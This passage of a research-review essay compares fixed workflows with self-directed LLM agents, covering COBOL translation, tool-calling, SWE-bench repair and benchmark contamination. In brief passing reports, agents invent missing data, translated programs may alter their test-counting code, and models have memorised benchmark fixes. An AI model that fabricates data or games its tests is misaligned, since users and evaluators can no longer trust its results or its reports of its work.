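Lwin and Kumar also conclude that fixed order reduces variation between runs. Their figures support this clearly only for Grok Code Fast 1, whose worst tenth was 1.8 points below its average with fixed order and 2.4 points below with model control. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gap was 1.3 points in both versions.

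### An unknown number of runs

Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they translated each program, and they report no significance tests, confidence intervals or standard deviations. With ten or fewer runs, the "worst tenth" would be a single run. They say they measured how consistently each version used its tools, but they give no results.

A study of coding agents suggests how many runs such a comparison needs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. When they repeated the whole test ten times with the same agent, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine repetitions per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. By that standard, ten repetitions would be enough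 to detect the two larger gaps in COBOL success rates but not the smallest. The accuracy gaps are even smaller, but accuracy averages over many tests and probably varies less.

Each gap is in the same direction for all three models, which would happen by chance one time in four for any one measure. Both versions translated the same programs, so a stronger test would compare them program by program. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with the McNemar test, which counts the tasks that only one of two versions solves on every run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the average of the worst runs and adds a confidence interval for the mean.

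A separate table of test results raises further doubts. In the arithmetic group, the original COBOL programs passed 4,352 tests and failed none, but the Python translations passed 4,390 with fixed order and 4,375 with model control. A faithful translation should not have more tests to pass than the original. The models may have changed the code that counts the tests when they translated it. The table also gives totals of 9,006 and 8,986 passed tests, but its rows add up to 9,084 and 9,029. These errors are about as large as the difference between the two versions, so the table cannot show which one was more accurate.

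Lwin also works at Astrio, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Astrio Labs describes its work as modernising old software.

The paper's summary emphasises the stability of fixed order but omits its lower success rate, which the results section reports. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed order costs less "without reducing translation quality". That is fair if quality means average accuracy, but fixed order produced fewer completely correct programs, which is their stricter measure. The saving in tokens is much harder to explain by chance than the difference in success rate, and is the best reason to prefer fixed order here.

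The task also suits a fixed order unusually well because its stages are clear and tests can check every result. Lwin and Kumar acknowledge that a fixed order may have a smaller advantage where such checks are weak or missing. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage their own steps better.

### The argument for writing loops in code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for fixed order in *LLM-as-Code*. They divide the work in a task into two kinds. Loops, branches and the order of steps have to run exactly as specified, and programming languages already do this reliably. Summarising a text or judging whether a result is good enough has no exact specification, so it needs a model. They consider it a mistake to let a language model control a loop, because the model samples its output from a probability distribution.

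In their example, an agent must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. It may fetch the first page again, skip the fifth, or write the report too early. A three-line loop visits all eight pages every time and calls the model only to write. A better model would make fewer mistakes but could not guarantee eight repetitions, and even a small error rate adds up over a long loop.

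The same argument applies to rules. One of their own agents had instructions for adding features to software, including one to run an automatic code checker before saving each change. A model may forget this instruction during a long task, but it can't skip the check if the program runs the checker itself.

How often models miscount depends on the model and the number of calls. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 32 tasks that each needed between 7 and 48 separate tool calls. Ten models made every required call in every task, but GPT-5 did so in only 71.9% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when a task needed up to 48, but began to leave some out at around 70 to 72.

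Patel and colleagues also let the models write a short script that made the calls. GPT-5's score rose to 96.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all the calls in a 100-call task. This is a compromise between the two designs, since the model decides what to repeat and code repeats it. It depends on the model writing a working script. On a broader set of tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 55.0% with scripts because it often wrote line breaks incorrectly.

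With a good model, the lack of a guarantee that every step will run may hardly matter for short loops. It matters more when a loop is long or when a single omission, such as a missed payment, would cause serious problems. Even a step that is guaranteed to run can go wrong. The fixed COBOL pipeline ran its stages in the right order every time, but about one translation in ten still failed.

Qi and colleagues support their argument with an agent that operates a computer using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the three groups of tasks it was built for, the agent did better than the model's published results, with at most 15 steps instead of 100.

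| Tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work | Claude Sonnet 4.6, published result | With loops in code |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

However, the published results come from a leaderboard whose agents used different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the loops into code, which the COBOL experiment was meant to do.

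### When the right steps are unknown

A guaranteed order is useful only if someone knows what the order should be. A loop over eight web pages, for example, will miss an answer on a ninth page that one of them links to. Qi and colleagues agree that a model may do better in control of open-ended research and other exploratory tasks. For tasks such as looking for security problems in software, they suggest a loop in which the model chooses each step, while the program limits the number of steps and checks whether to stop.

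Some tasks have a natural order. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns customs codes to products. The codes form a hierarchy of chapters, headings and subheadings, so the system always works through the same six stages, from extracting the product's features to choosing a code and citing the rules behind it. It found the right six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products. The fixed stages also made errors easy to locate. In 102 of the 158 cases where the system chose the wrong four-digit heading, the right one reached the ranking stage but was not ranked first. The researchers did not test the same products with an agent that plans its own steps, and do not claim that such planning is bad in general.

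In other tasks, a suitable order exists but is hard to write down in advance. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 650 business procedures that used tools such as Slack and Salesforce. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow, including branches and loops, before it saw any input. Code then ran the workflow on about five inputs without calling the model again. In the other condition, the model chose one tool call at a time and read each result.

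Working step by step was more accurate for every model, by 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 points for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best of the recent models. In the three models for which Liu and colleagues compared costs, the step-by-step agents made 23.2 times as many model calls on average. The score partly measures how closely a run matches a reference workflow, so it may penalise valid alternatives in both conditions.

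Each procedure came with that reference workflow, which worked on all the inputs, so a correct fixed order always existed. The models often failed to write one. Many of their workflows could not run, usually because a tool call had the wrong arguments or a step referred incorrectly to an earlier result. A step-by-step agent can see the earlier result before it writes the next call.

Liu and colleagues then gave eight models up to three rounds to run their workflows on two inputs per procedure, read the results and revise the code. Accuracy on the remaining inputs rose by 6.1 points on average. The finished workflows still ran without further model calls.

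## Nineteen tasks solved by a fixed workflow, a ReAct agent and a single call

The COBOL experiment covered only one kind of work. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen benchmark tasks, from puzzles about dates to customer service for a shop. It compares a fixed workflow, a ReAct agent that chooses the order of its steps, and a single model call with no tools. The paper reports only average scores, so unlike the COBOL figures, its results don't show how bad the worst runs were.

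### Pseudo-tools and the three conditions

A model reads its whole context at every step, including any earlier mistakes, but a tool receives only the arguments of the call. Kumar and colleagues use this difference to divide reasoning into parts. A program or agent calls their pseudo-tools like ordinary tools, but each one passes its arguments to a language model, which answers without the rest of the conversation. One set of tools for medical calculations, for example, identifies the right formula, extracts the patient's values and computes the result. The step that extracts the values doesn't need the reasoning that led to the formula.

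To create a pseudo-tool, a programmer writes its name, the types of its inputs and output, and a description of what it should do. The harness turns these into a prompt. The programmer can later switch the pseudo-tool to a cheaper model, or replace it with ordinary code, without changing the rest of the system.

All three conditions used the model DeepSeek-V3.1:

- In the workflow, a hand-written Python program calls the tools and pseudo-tools in an order fixed by its code.
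- The ReAct agent has the same tools and pseudo-tools but chooses the order itself.
- The single call uses the same prompt as the ReAct agent, without any tools.

### Where each design did best

The workflow had the highest score on eleven tasks, ReAct on five and the single call on three. The table shows the percentage of correct results for eight of the tasks and the cost in dollars per 100 problems.

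| Task | Workflow | ReAct | Single call | Workflow cost | ReAct cost | Single-call cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances (FinQA) | 75 | 32 | 62 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Work with patient records (MedAgentBench) | 87 | 69 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| US income tax | 50 | 15 | 11 | 1.01 | 3.49 | 0.68 |
| Airline baggage fees | 98 | 89 | 41 | 0.97 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| Date puzzles | 84 | 93 | 52 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
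| Customer service for a shop | 52 | 56 | 11 | 4.75 | 7.03 | 3.50 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63 | 72 | 93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 30 | 35 | 53 | 0.63 | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64 | 56 | 47 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 0.44 |

ReAct cost more than the workflow on every task, and 2.4 times as much on average. The difference in accuracy was less uniform. The workflow led ReAct by eight percentage points overall, but by only four without FinQA and income tax. Most of the tests had only about 100 problems. By a rough calculation from the size of each test, seven of the workflow's leads are too large to plausibly be chance. ReAct's leads on date puzzles and on arithmetic problems with tables are borderline, and its other leads could easily be chance.

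The workflow did best where a person could write down the steps in advance. An income tax calculation follows the same rules for every taxpayer, and a FinQA question usually requires finding some figures and doing arithmetic with them. On FinQA, the ReAct agent was right about half as often as the same model with no tools. The tools helped in the workflow, so the problem came from letting the model manage them. Kumar and colleagues report that the agents' tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or content.

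A single call is unsuitable for tasks that need outside data. It scored zero on MedAgentBench, where the model has to read and update patient records, and 11% on customer service. A fixed workflow is also harder to write for customer service, because the next step depends on what the customer says. Although the workflow for this task used a pseudo-tool to choose between several variants, ReAct solved about two more of the 54 problems.

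The penguin and shape problems are short enough for a model to solve in a single call. Dividing them into steps can lose information, and the small error rates of the steps add up. The workflow for shapes, for example, has seven pseudo-tools. Dividing the work helped with murder mysteries, where the model has to weigh evidence about several suspects. The workflow solved 68% of them and the single call 52%.

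Text length is only part of the explanation, however. Questions about the contract rules of the NBA, the American basketball league, need a long prompt, judging by the cost of $1.42 per 100 single calls, but the single call still scored highest on them, by about three problems out of 46. Kumar and colleagues did not vary text length, the number of steps or the need for data separately, so these explanations remain untested.

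They did test a design between the workflow and ReAct. For each problem, the model wrote a complete program of tool calls before it saw any results, much like a plan-first agent. This design averaged 49% at $0.90 per 100 problems. It did better than both other designs at tracking objects through a story (67%), but scored only 18% on FinQA and 2% on the NBA questions.

A stronger model may get more out of such programs. *OOPMAS* (2026) compared AFlow's fixed workflows with new ones written for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow was right 65.4% of the time and the new ones 51.0%. With GPT-5.2, the new workflows were right 92.4% of the time, about 27 points more than the fixed one.

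### Unequal tuning

Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks building and tuning these systems. Each researcher worked on one to three benchmarks and tried different tools, prompts and agent loops on development data. This work produced the workflows in the table. The ReAct agents were not tuned to a comparable degree. They used the same tools, but their prompt was a default that the harness built from the task description.

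The researchers chose this comparison because it removes exactly the information that the hand-written workflow contains. That information includes both a person's knowledge of which steps work and the rule that the program must follow them. The main comparison doesn't include a ReAct agent that has the recommended steps in its prompt but is free to depart from them, which would separate the effects of the two. Kumar and colleagues say that tuning agents is slow and expensive, and that some poorly planned ReAct experiments cost them hundreds of dollars.

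Their own results show how much tuning can matter. When they wrote and tuned prompts by hand for the design without tools, its average rose from 47% to 56%, equal to ReAct's, and it cost $0.46 per 100 problems. Some of these prompts used a second call to extract the answer. The nine-point gain is larger than the workflow's eight-point lead over ReAct, and the tuned prompts beat the workflow on nine of the nineteen tasks. Much of the gain came from instructions that described a procedure to follow. Without such instructions, the average was 50%.

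Two other details weaken the comparison. Kumar and colleagues say they kept the test problems out of the tuning, but they list no development problems for MedAgentBench, one of the workflow's clearest wins. They also report three different scores for ReAct with hand-made tools on the murder mysteries (62%, 57% and 48%), at least one of which comes from an earlier version of the model. The workflow led by only six points on that task, so small changes in the set-up could matter as much as the choice of design. The difference in cost is much larger and more consistent, and is the stronger evidence for the workflow.

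### Learning tools and workflows from recorded runs

Writing a workflow by hand takes time, so Kumar and colleagues also tried to automate it, starting with the tools. A model read recorded runs that had ended in a correct answer and labelled each thought with a short description, such as "verify suspect alibi". It merged labels with the same meaning, kept the five most common, and wrote a pseudo-tool for each. A ReAct agent then used these five instead of the hand-made tools.

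They learned workflows in two ways. In the first, a coding model read descriptions of the tools and examples of successful tool calls, then wrote several candidate programs. The harness ran them on training problems and sent the best program's failures back to the model for another round. The program could decline a problem, and a single model call then answered it.

The second method improved a workflow through repeated edits. It started from the hand-written workflow or from one a model had composed from the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the code, its costs and some failed cases, and proposed a change. The harness kept the change if the workflow then solved more training problems, or if it solved as many training problems as before and more evaluation problems.

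On the eight tasks that Kumar and colleagues selected, the hand-written workflows averaged 55% and the best learned ones 76%. But some of that gain came from programs that never called a model, which both methods produced on trip planning, meeting planning and the NBA questions. These programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, extracted facts by matching patterns in the text and then searched for a solution. Several scored 100%, and most also worked on new problems. However, they bypassed the tools the designer meant the system to use, and they might fail if the problems were worded less regularly.

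No such shortcuts appeared in the test's three kinds of mystery and logic story, so their results are a better guide. The table averages those results.

| Design | Correct | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow, hand-made tools | 62% | $0.36 |
| ReAct, hand-made tools | 43% | $0.53 |
| ReAct, learned tools | 71% | $3.48 |
| Workflow from recorded runs, hand-made tools | 64% | $0.69 |
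| Workflow from repeated editing, hand-made tools | 73% | $0.37 |
| Workflow from repeated editing, learned tools | 68% | $0.65 |

With learned tools, ReAct did better than the hand-written workflow. Much of its earlier deficit on these tasks therefore came from poorly suited tools rather than its freedom to choose the order of steps. It still cost almost ten times as much as the workflow.

The scores for repeated editing are probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues chose the version that did best on the evaluation problems and reported its score on those same problems. In one run on the penguin questions, the best version scored 92.3% and the final version scored 76.9%. Of 30 editing runs on fifteen tasks, 16 improved on the workflow they started with.

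A later experiment with newer models shows how much a learned workflow can save when the same request recurs. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded 46 runs in which an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash successfully handled requests in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The requests were of three kinds: following certain artists, moving one alarm and disabling the rest, and removing songs released before or after a given year.

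A second agent read the runs and wrote a workflow for each kind of request, using code wherever it could. The workflow for songs needed no model. The one for artists called a model once, to match the user's words to one of the genres in the app. Each such call could only pick from a list of options.

On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent 29 times. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. To find out when this saving repays the cost of building the workflow, García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate

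runs needed = cost of recording and building / (agent's cost per run − workflow's cost per run)

For songs, this is $0.126 / $0.0041 ≈ 31 runs. It is 41 for alarms and 50 for artists. The agent is cheaper for a request that comes up only a few times.

Workflows built from a single recorded run succeeded in all ten new cases for artists, but in only four of ten for alarms and two of ten for songs. If the only recorded user wanted an alarm moved earlier, the workflow treated that direction as fixed, because nothing in the run showed that another user might want it later. Three runs were enough for all three requests. However, the new cases changed only the data and reused wordings from the recorded runs, so they did not test unfamiliar phrasing.

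All the recorded runs had also succeeded. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that a workflow learned only from successes may have no valid next step the first time a prerequisite fails.

### Looser and tighter instructions

A designer can also write a procedure into the agent's instructions and leave the model in control. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) tested this on twelve tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do. The agent, built on GPT-4o, worked in a simulated office with a file store, a customer database, a chat program and a list of open jobs.

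Each task came with a loose and a tight set of instructions. In one task, the agent had to compare each beneficiary's share of a trust in the customer database with the share in the trust deed. The loose version named the sources and the columns of the report but left the method open. The tight version listed five steps, added a column for the difference, and required the agent to read local copies of the files first and upload the result. Automatic checks then tested, for example, whether the figures were right and the report was in the correct folder.

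| | Loose instructions | Tight instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Tasks fully solved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The entire gain of ten checks came from four tasks in which the agent with loose instructions had trouble reaching its data. When it had to add up a client's assets, for example, it never opened the three files it needed and passed one check out of five, but with tight instructions it passed all five. Scores did not improve on the three tasks that required sending messages, arranging a meeting or updating the list of jobs, because the agent still could not reliably operate the programs needed for them.

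The files were in the agent's workspace in both versions, but only the tight instructions mentioned this. At least part of the gain therefore came from extra information rather than reduced freedom. Agents that couldn't find the data sometimes invented it, and the tight instructions made this much less common. Because the test used only twelve tasks and one older model, the size of the effect is uncertain.

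More detailed instructions do not always make agents more successful. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compared detailed and concise instructions in 1,859 matched pairs of runs by agents that operate software through its screen. The agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, which is no clear difference, but the detailed instructions kept them closer to the required path. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a detailed example specifies a path that doesn't fit the task.

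Instructions help more when they supply expertise that the model lacks. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures, sometimes with scripts and examples, for 87 tasks. The procedures explained how to handle a type of problem without giving the answer to any specific one. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. So the ReAct agents in the nineteen-task comparison would probably also have done better with the recommended steps in their prompts.

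The source of the procedure matters too. When three of the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their own procedures before starting, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of agents with no procedure. Some of these procedures were wrong but confidently worded, and others were never found by the agents. Automatic methods can do better if they optimise the procedure. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports success rates of 60.7% with its automatically optimised procedures, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none.

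## Repairing software bugs: from fixed pipelines to open-ended agents

In software repair, the value of letting a model choose its own steps has changed as models have improved. In 2024, a fixed pipeline beat existing open-source agents and cost less than most of them. By late 2026, agents with almost no prescribed procedure were solving nearly every task in a newer, harder test.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The system has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, mainly bug fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented another subset, of 500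 tasks that people had checked.

### An agent and a pipeline in 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let the model search, open, edit and run files in any order. As in ReAct, the agent writes a thought and a command at each step, and it decides when to submit its patch. The researchers thought standard commands suited people better than models, so they wrote simpler ones. A search returns at most 50 results, a viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the harness rejects it and prompts the model to try again.

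With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench set and 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite. On SWE-bench Lite, the same model solved 11.0% with only a standard command-line shell, and 2.7% when a program retrieved relevant files and asked it for a patch.

Freedom to explore therefore helped even then, but agents often got stuck. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of runs on the full set. Agents eventually succeeded with 90.5% of the edits they attempted, but with only 57.2% once the first try had failed, which implies that about 22% of first tries failed. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

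An extra tool could also lower performance. One version of the search command showed matches one at a time, and agents tended to look through all of them until they ran out of money or context. They solved 12.0% of the tasks with this command, compared with 15.7% when they had no special search command.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned in *Agentless* whether software repair needed agents. They argued that models often used tools incorrectly, which wasted calls and affected later steps. They also thought agents had too many possible actions and too few checks on them, and that a run of 30 or 40 turns was hard to debug. Finally, they argued that models were poor at recognising misleading information, so one wrong step could distort every later decision.

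Their alternative, Agentless, always goes through the same three stages:

1. **Locate.** The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the ones that look suspicious. A search by embeddings adds others. The model then narrows the top three files down to classes and functions, and finally to places to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 patches, ten for each of four sets of places to edit.
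3. **Validate.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs one of these and the project's existing tests on the patches, keeps the patches that do best, and submits the most common one.

Agentless with GPT-4o solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per task. Xia and colleagues list SWE-agent with GPT-4 at 18.0% and $2.51. The SWE-agent paper gives a lower cost, $1.67, but that average covers only the tasks the agent solved.

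Some of this gap comes from the newer model. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that also used GPT-4o, solved 92 tasks, only four fewer than Agentless. Several commercial systems did better than both, and the best solved 43.0%, but their makers had not published the code. The results show that a fixed pipeline could compete with the agents of 2024 at a low price, but not that agents were a mistake.

The validation stage was less reliable than the overall score suggests. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests. The other 119 would have rejected a correct patch. Agentless ignores the new test if no patch passes it, which limits the damage. Reflexion had the same problem with tests the model wrote for itself.

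### The same model in both designs

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which design is better. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 systems and found that results reported under the same benchmark name often involve different models, numbers of attempts or versions of the benchmark. A few results allow a comparison of designs with the same model, and the table below shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in each case. Most of the figures come from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The agent score for DeepSeek-R1 comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a random sample of 50 tasks.

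| Model | Fixed stages, best of 40 patches | SWE-agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4 | 48.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well in both designs, although the pipeline could choose from 40 patches and the agent had a single attempt. The number of attempts also explains why Kimi-Dev appears to do better with fixed stages. With one patch and one test, its pipeline solved 48.0% of the tasks, almost exactly the agent's score. However, Kimi-Dev received extra training before it was used as an agent, so the two columns are for slightly different versions of the model.

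The agent's success rate rose faster with repeated attempts than the pipeline's. If someone could always pick out a correct patch when there was one, the agent would solve 74.0% of the tasks with ten runs, and the pipeline would solve 73.8% with 30 attempts. But an agent run can take up to 100 turns, so fewer attempts don't necessarily mean less computation.

The most striking case is DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the better models of its time in the pipeline but solved none of the 50 tasks as an agent. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 24% of them. R1's failure may be partly due to a technical mismatch between the model and the harness. Even so, a model can be good at each stage of a repair but unable to manage the whole job, and a fixed pipeline is the better choice for such a model.

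### Stronger models, agent training or better harnesses

The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell. Each turn, the model writes one command and the harness runs it. The design is close to that of the plain-shell agent that solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024. *ProgramBench* (2026) argues that such a minimal design gives no model an unfair advantage, and many researchers now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models. *CrossSWE* (2026), for example, runs five models in it with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task.

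This simple agent's scores depend heavily on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 9.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 58.4% for o3 and 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 82.6% for GPT-5.5. The harness contains too little to account for a rise this large, so the improvement must come from the models.

A model can be stronger, however, because it has greater general ability or because it was trained specifically on agent runs. Developers of commercial models rarely separate the two, but experiments with open models suggest that the training matters a great deal. *SWE-TRACE* trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on agent runs, and it solved 38.9% of the tasks using the mini-SWE-agent harness. In the same harness, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 30 times as many parameters, solved 26.0%.

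Skills learned for the separate stages of a pipeline can also carry over to an agent that chooses its own steps. Kimi-Dev first learned to locate bugs, write patches and write tests as separate tasks. Yang, Wang and colleagues then trained both Kimi-Dev and its base model on recorded agent runs. Kimi-Dev needed about 2²³ tokens of these runs to reach the base model's best score, while the base model needed 1.5 × 2²⁸, about 48 times as many.

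An unsuitable harness can still greatly lower a good model's score. gpt-oss-120b solved 26.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 62.4% in OpenAI's own harness, although its reasoning settings may have differed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, o4-mini solved 54% of the 50 tasks with SWE-agent and 6% with a general-purpose agent.

The choice between reasonable harnesses matters much less for recent models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 642 repair tasks, with mini-SWE-agent and with two harnesses that have special tools for reading, searching and editing. Across harnesses, scores varied by less than two percentage points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. They varied by 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three, but its best and worst results both came from harnesses with special tools. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded, the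 model 2.7% and the task 32%. Scores were so close to 100% that neither the model nor the harness could make much difference.

The special tools did affect token use for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one of these harnesses and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each harness.

More elaborate harnesses are not reliably better on older tasks either. In *Terminal Agents* (2026), two variants of a model each solved 167 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with mini-SWE-agent. They solved 175 and 176 with SWE-agent, and 155 each with OpenHands, another open-source agent.

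All the harnesses in these recent comparisons let the model choose the order of steps, so the comparisons do not show how a fixed pipeline would perform with a 2026 model. The closest evidence is in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, where DeepSeek V3 solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and the later DeepSeek V3.2 solved 70.0% with mini-SWE-agent, but these results differ in both model and design. The case against free agents is much weaker now because models make far fewer of the mistakes that Xia and colleagues described. It is less certain whether the freedom itself raises scores, and by how much.

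### Why test results help a free agent

More freedom should help somewhat in bug repair, because Agentless runs its tests only after it has written all its patches. A failed test can eliminate a patch, but the model never receives the error message or corrects the patch. If all 40 patches contain a small mistake, the pipeline still submits one of them.

An agent can write a short script that triggers the bug, change the code, run the script again and use the new error message to decide what to change next. SWE-agent often worked this way. In the tasks it solved, editing a file and running Python were the two most common actions at every turn from the fifth onward. The next useful step depends on an error message that nobody can know in advance. The COBOL translation task also had tests, but its stages were clear from the start.

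Yang, Wang and colleagues estimated how much this part of a run contributes. They marked the point in each Kimi-Dev run where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet tested it. Over three runs of the 500 tasks, the fix was right at that point in 605 of the 1,500 cases (40.3%) and at the end of the run in 718 (47.9%). The gain of 7.5 percentage points combines the effects of writing tests, reading their results and thinking again, which the researchers could not separate.

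Newer models show a similar pattern. Dan and colleagues found that agents that tested after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a task, controlling for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Part of the difference may be because bugs that are easy to test are also easier to fix. The typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one, so agents were not failing because they gave up early.

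Test results help only if the tests check the right thing. An agent can't see the hidden tests during the run, so if it misunderstands an issue, it may write a wrong patch and then a test that the patch passes.

### Putting stages and checks back

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a system from the technology company Fujitsu, was designed to reduce this problem. It builds on mini-SWE-agent and divides each run into eight phases. The agent reproduces the bug, writes a test that fails because of it, locates the faulty code, finds existing tests that must keep passing, fixes the code, verifies the fix, closes the issue and writes a report. The model chooses its own commands within a phase. When it finishes the phase or gives up on it, the harness selects the next one from a fixed chart. Most of the repeated work alternated between fixing and verifying, and in 18.2% of the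 recorded runs the agent gave up on verifying a patch at least once.

The system attempts each task eight times with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Each run leaves a patch and a set of tests, and the harness then tries every run's tests on every patch. A patch's score is

average over the runs' tests of (0.3 × *B* + 0.7 × *R*)

where *B* is the share of bug tests that the patch passes and *R* is the share of tests for existing behaviour that it passes. Bahrami and colleagues gave *R* more weight because they consider breaking working code the costlier error. If patches tie, the shortest one wins.

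They compared several ways of choosing the final patch for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One run (average of the eight) | 338.6 | 67.7% |
| Eight runs, each patch scored by its own run's tests (estimate) | 346 | 69.2% |
| Eight runs, first patch when ordered by size | 362 | 72.4% |
| Eight runs, each patch scored by all the runs' tests | 376 | 75.2% |
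| Eight runs, perfect choice | 408 | 81.6% |

The official evaluation counted 374 solved tasks for the full system instead of 376. With tests from the same run, the system solved only about seven more tasks than a single run did on average, which fits the idea that a patch and its tests tend to share the same misunderstanding. With tests from all the runs, it solved about 37 more than the single-run average. But ordering the patches by size, without the new scoring, gave 23 of those 37, and patch length also settled ties in 304 tasks. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from a preference for small changes.

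These comparisons vary only the number of runs and the method of choosing between them. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test removing the phases, the saved notes or the special tools. They also give no result for the same model in ordinary mini-SWE-agent. The experiment is good evidence that checking several attempts against one another helps, but it doesn't show whether adding the phases back helped.

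The remaining failures suggest a limit to what a procedure can do. For 115 of the 126 unsolved tasks, the agent produced a patch that applied to the code without technical problems but did not fix the bug. On 128 Java tasks, the agent went through the phases in similar proportions but solved only 32.0%, although some of those failures came from the Java test programs.

### When the benchmark wears out

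Small differences in SWE-bench Verified scores can no longer reliably show which leading system is better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks and solutions had entered models' training data. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI found that models from three leading companies, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes. A memorised fix can raise a model's score in any harness, so contamination distorts comparisons over time more than comparisons of two designs with the same model.

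OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages, but that test soon had problems too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Dan and colleagues then reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. In one faulty task, the program had to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample". Agents that followed the instructions wrote "Sample.app" and failed.

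The repaired version has 642 tasks, with a separate score for the 51 hardest. The table shows the percentage solved by some of the systems tested in October 2026.

| Model | Harness | All tasks | 51 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
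| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

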